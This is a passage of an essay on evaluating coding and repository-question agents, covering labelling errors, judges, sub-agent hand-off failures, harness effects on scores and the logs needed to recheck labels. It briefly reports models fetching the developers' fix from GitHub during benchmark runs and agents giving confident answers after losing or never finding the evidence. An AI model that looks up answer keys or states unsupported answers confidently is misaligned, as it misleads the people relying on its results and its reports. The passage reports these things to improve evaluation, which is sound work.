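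A keyword-based system abstained on all 32 controls but on only 34% of the 50 natural cases. On all 427 samples, abstaining raised its success rate from 46.1% to 49.6%. With the controls removed and the threshold recalibrated, abstaining lowered the success rate from 49.9% to 29.4%, because the system rejected too many questions that had an answer. Qin and Xie were right to report the controls and natural cases separately, because spotting the wrong repository is much easier than recognising that a plausible bug report has its cause elsewhere.

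An empty gold set is better evidence that no file needs changing than that no file is worth reading. A developer who concludes that a dependency caused a crash, for example, has probably read the local code that calls it.

Agents also have trouble deciding not to change anything. Mehta applied the gold patch before giving agents the bug reports, so the bugs were already fixed. All four models still submitted edits in 60% to 90% of runs.

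### How tools shape a label

People who label repositories use many of the same tools as agents, and can miss the same things. Here is how that could happen in the timeout project:

| Cause | What happens | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | A search prints the first 50 matches, and production.env is the 60th | "30 seconds" |
| Missed search term | A case-sensitive search for `timeout` doesn't match `HTTP_TIMEOUT=10` | "30 seconds" |
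| Dynamic dispatch | The program chooses between two connection classes while running, and the annotator reads the one it doesn't use | That class's timeout |
| Generated code | The build creates a settings file that isn't in the repository before the build | The value before the build |
| Environment variable | The annotator's own computer sets HTTP_TIMEOUT to 5 | "5 seconds" |
| Failed test environment | The test can't open a network connection | "The timeout doesn't work" |

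ContextBench's case studies include an example of a misleading search. In one Django issue, the project ignored time zones when it used several databases. An agent in OpenHands searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code, and it fixed only that code, although its directory listing had shown the SQLite and Oracle code and it had reproduced the bug in SQLite. An annotator who trusted the same search would have marked too few files and graded the patch too generously.

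The test environment can produce a wrong label even when the agent's work is correct. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave agents one copy of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, but grading used a different copy. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. Those crashes point to a problem with the setup and shouldn't count as failed solutions without another run.

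Access to the web creates the opposite problem, because models can look up the fix. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. But the search tools in OpenCode, one of their harnesses, need to download a program the first time they run. If that program had not been installed before the network was blocked, OpenCode would have looked worse for a reason unrelated to its design.

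### Should the judge see the repository?

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues gave their LLM judge the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the repository. Such a judge can detect a contradiction with the reference, a missing fact or an inconsistent argument. They also had it score whether code evidence supports the reasoning, which it can't check without the files. It also can't tell whether an extra claim is a useful discovery or made up.

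A judge with access to the repository can open production.env and notice if the reference wrongly gives "30 seconds". It can also check a route to the answer that the reference doesn't list, or run a test. These are large advantages when the answer is spread over many files, since a reference is unlikely to mention every relevant one.

But the judge then has to search, and its searches can fail. Suppose the correct answer is "10 seconds", but an agent answers "30 seconds" and cites settings.py:6. A judge that opens only the cited file will find a default of 30 and may accept the wrong answer. Another judge may find the outdated README and reject a correct answer of "10 seconds". Two runs of the same judge can also open different files, so the verdict may vary more between runs. Searching also makes each verdict cost more.

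The judge also treats agents unfairly if it overrules a wrong reference for one and follows it for the next. It is safer for the judge to grade against the reference and flag any conflict with the code. A person then settles the conflict, corrects the reference if necessary, and has every stored answer to that question regraded. When the judge finds nothing to support a claim, it should report "not found" and list its searches, as an agent should.

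### Failures at the hand-off

Some agents add another layer between the files and the answer. In the sub-agent system that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested in August 2026, a planner delegates searches to a sub-agent with its own working memory. The sub-agent reads the files and returns a condensed report. This keeps irrelevant text away from the planner, but sub-agents made 69% of all tool calls, and the planner couldn't see the results of those calls.

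The sub-agent can find a fact and leave it out of its report to the planner. For example, it might read both settings.py and production.env but report only that "the timeout is configurable and defaults to 30 seconds". The planner then answers "30 seconds" and has no record of production.env.

The researchers classified what went wrong in every answer that scored below 50 out of 100. They condensed each run into a record of the question, reference answer, agent's answer, judge's explanation and sequence of tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then assigned each failure one of six causes and, separately, one of five symptoms, such as a wrong entity or no answer at all. Two of the researchers also coded 400 of the 1,621 failures, and their final labels agreed with Claude's, with a kappa of 0.82.

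| Cause | Index search | Planner with sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-off produced no usable result, or the planner didn't use it | 0 | 414 (41.8%) |
| Long searches never reached the right code | 338 (53.6%) | 242 (24.4%) |
| The agent answered after little or no reading | 114 (18.1%) | 59 (6.0%) |
| The agent misread the right file | 108 (17.1%) | 53 (5.4%) |
| The agent got stuck in a loop or stalled | 18 (2.9%) | 134 (13.5%) |
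| The tools returned errors | 53 (8.4%) | 88 (8.9%) |
| All failures | 631 | 990 |

Hand-off failures made up 41.8% of the sub-agent system's failures, or about 14% of all its runs. In 91% of them, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, and a user can't tell from the planner's answer that evidence was lost in the hand-off. The problem isn't limited to hand-offs, since the agents also gave an answer in 94% of the cases where searches missed the right code.

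The exact share depends on the coding scheme. Each failure gets only one cause, and a sub-agent that searches unsuccessfully and returns a useless report could fit either of the first two rows. The six causes don't include an error in the reference or in the judge's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, and the engineers who checked its verdicts sometimes disagreed with them. Some of the 990 answers may have been acceptable, yet each was still assigned a cause of failure. A seventh code for labelling errors would have shown how many of these answers were acceptable.

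Removing the hand-off might not have fixed all 414 answers, because a single agent given the same questions might have failed some of them in another way. Still, the human check supports the classification, and hand-offs were clearly a major source of problems in this system.

### Does the score belong to the model?

It seems wrong to attribute a score to the model alone if the harness can lose an answer the model has found. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at Tessl, a vendor in this field, argue that a leaderboard entry measures a whole system, including the harness, the environment and settings such as how much computing the model may use before it answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes a similar case, with examples such as Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

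The natural reply is that researchers can compare models by putting them all in the same harness. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, accept this, although they also want leaderboards to rank pairs of model and harness. A fixed harness does remove one source of confusion. It doesn't guarantee that the result would hold in another harness, as two of the models in the index-search study show. These are their pass rates on the same 720 questions:

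| Search method | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index search | 89.3% | 68.8% | Gemini, by 20.5 points |
| Planner with sub-agent | 39.7% | 58.2% | Qwen, by 18.5 points |

Both comparisons use a fixed system, but they have different winners. We can conclude from the first row that Gemini is better with this index search, but it would be misleading to say that it is better at repository questions in general. A company that already uses that search system needs only the narrower claim.

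Such large effects may be unusual for issue resolution. Liu and Han ran seven models in three production harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. No harness was consistently best, and on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run.

Some pairings of model and harness still affected scores. On 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Liu and Han link this to replies that reached the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. As a result, on the first run of each model-harness pair, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen by 3.4 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 12.8 in OpenCode. DeepSeek was ahead in both, but most of its lead in OpenCode came from the pairing of Qwen with that harness.

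Harness effects appear larger on leaderboards. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, among models on the SWE-bench leaderboard with more than one harness, the median gap between a model's best and worst entries was 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points between repeat submissions of the same model and harness. But different teams submitted these entries at different times, so the gap may also reflect differences in settings and effort. Liu and Han's experiment controls for more of these differences, so it is better evidence of the effect of switching between well-maintained harnesses.

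SWE-Bench Pro V2 also suggests that the harness has a small average effect. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. At a success rate near 50%, the model and harness figures correspond to typical differences of about 8 percentage points between models and 3 between harnesses.

The score therefore measures the model and harness together. Testing each model in two harnesses, with repeated runs, would show whether the ranking of models stays the same when the harness changes. If it does, crediting the models is reasonable. There is more reason to expect the ranking to change in repository question answering, where the search system determines what the model can read.

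### What someone needs to recheck a label

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment, which is a short code that changes if any of its files change. That is a good minimum for identifying what somebody tested. Rechecking an individual label takes more, in addition to the pinned commit and stated configuration that any reference answer needs:

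| Record | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, date and effort setting | Whether two runs used the same model in the same way |
| Harness version, tools, and limits on steps, time and output | Whether a failure came from a limit |
| Network access and installed software | Whether the agent could look up the fix, and whether its tools worked |
| Every tool call and its output, including a sub-agent's, with any truncation marked | What the agent could have known |
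| All accepted evidence sets, and the searches behind any "not found" | Whether the agent took a valid route that nobody had listed |
| The judge's model, prompt, opened files and stated reason | Whether the verdict follows from what the judge saw |

Time and step limits can directly determine how a run is labelled. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues stopped each run after 900 seconds or 80 steps and counted any run that reached a limit as a failure. This rule is reasonable for comparing systems under equal limits, but such a failure doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the code.

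Version numbers need to be exact too. Liu and Han pinned their harnesses, but their runs used several releases of Claude Code, from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. They list which releases they used with each model, so readers can check whether the software changed between the runs they are comparing.

Companies update or withdraw the models they host, so repeating an old run exactly may be impossible. An outsider who has the full log can still recheck the run's label. If an annotator recorded "no other file sets HTTP_TIMEOUT" and the log shows that the search stopped after 50 matches, the outsider can run the complete search at the same commit and correct the label if it is wrong.
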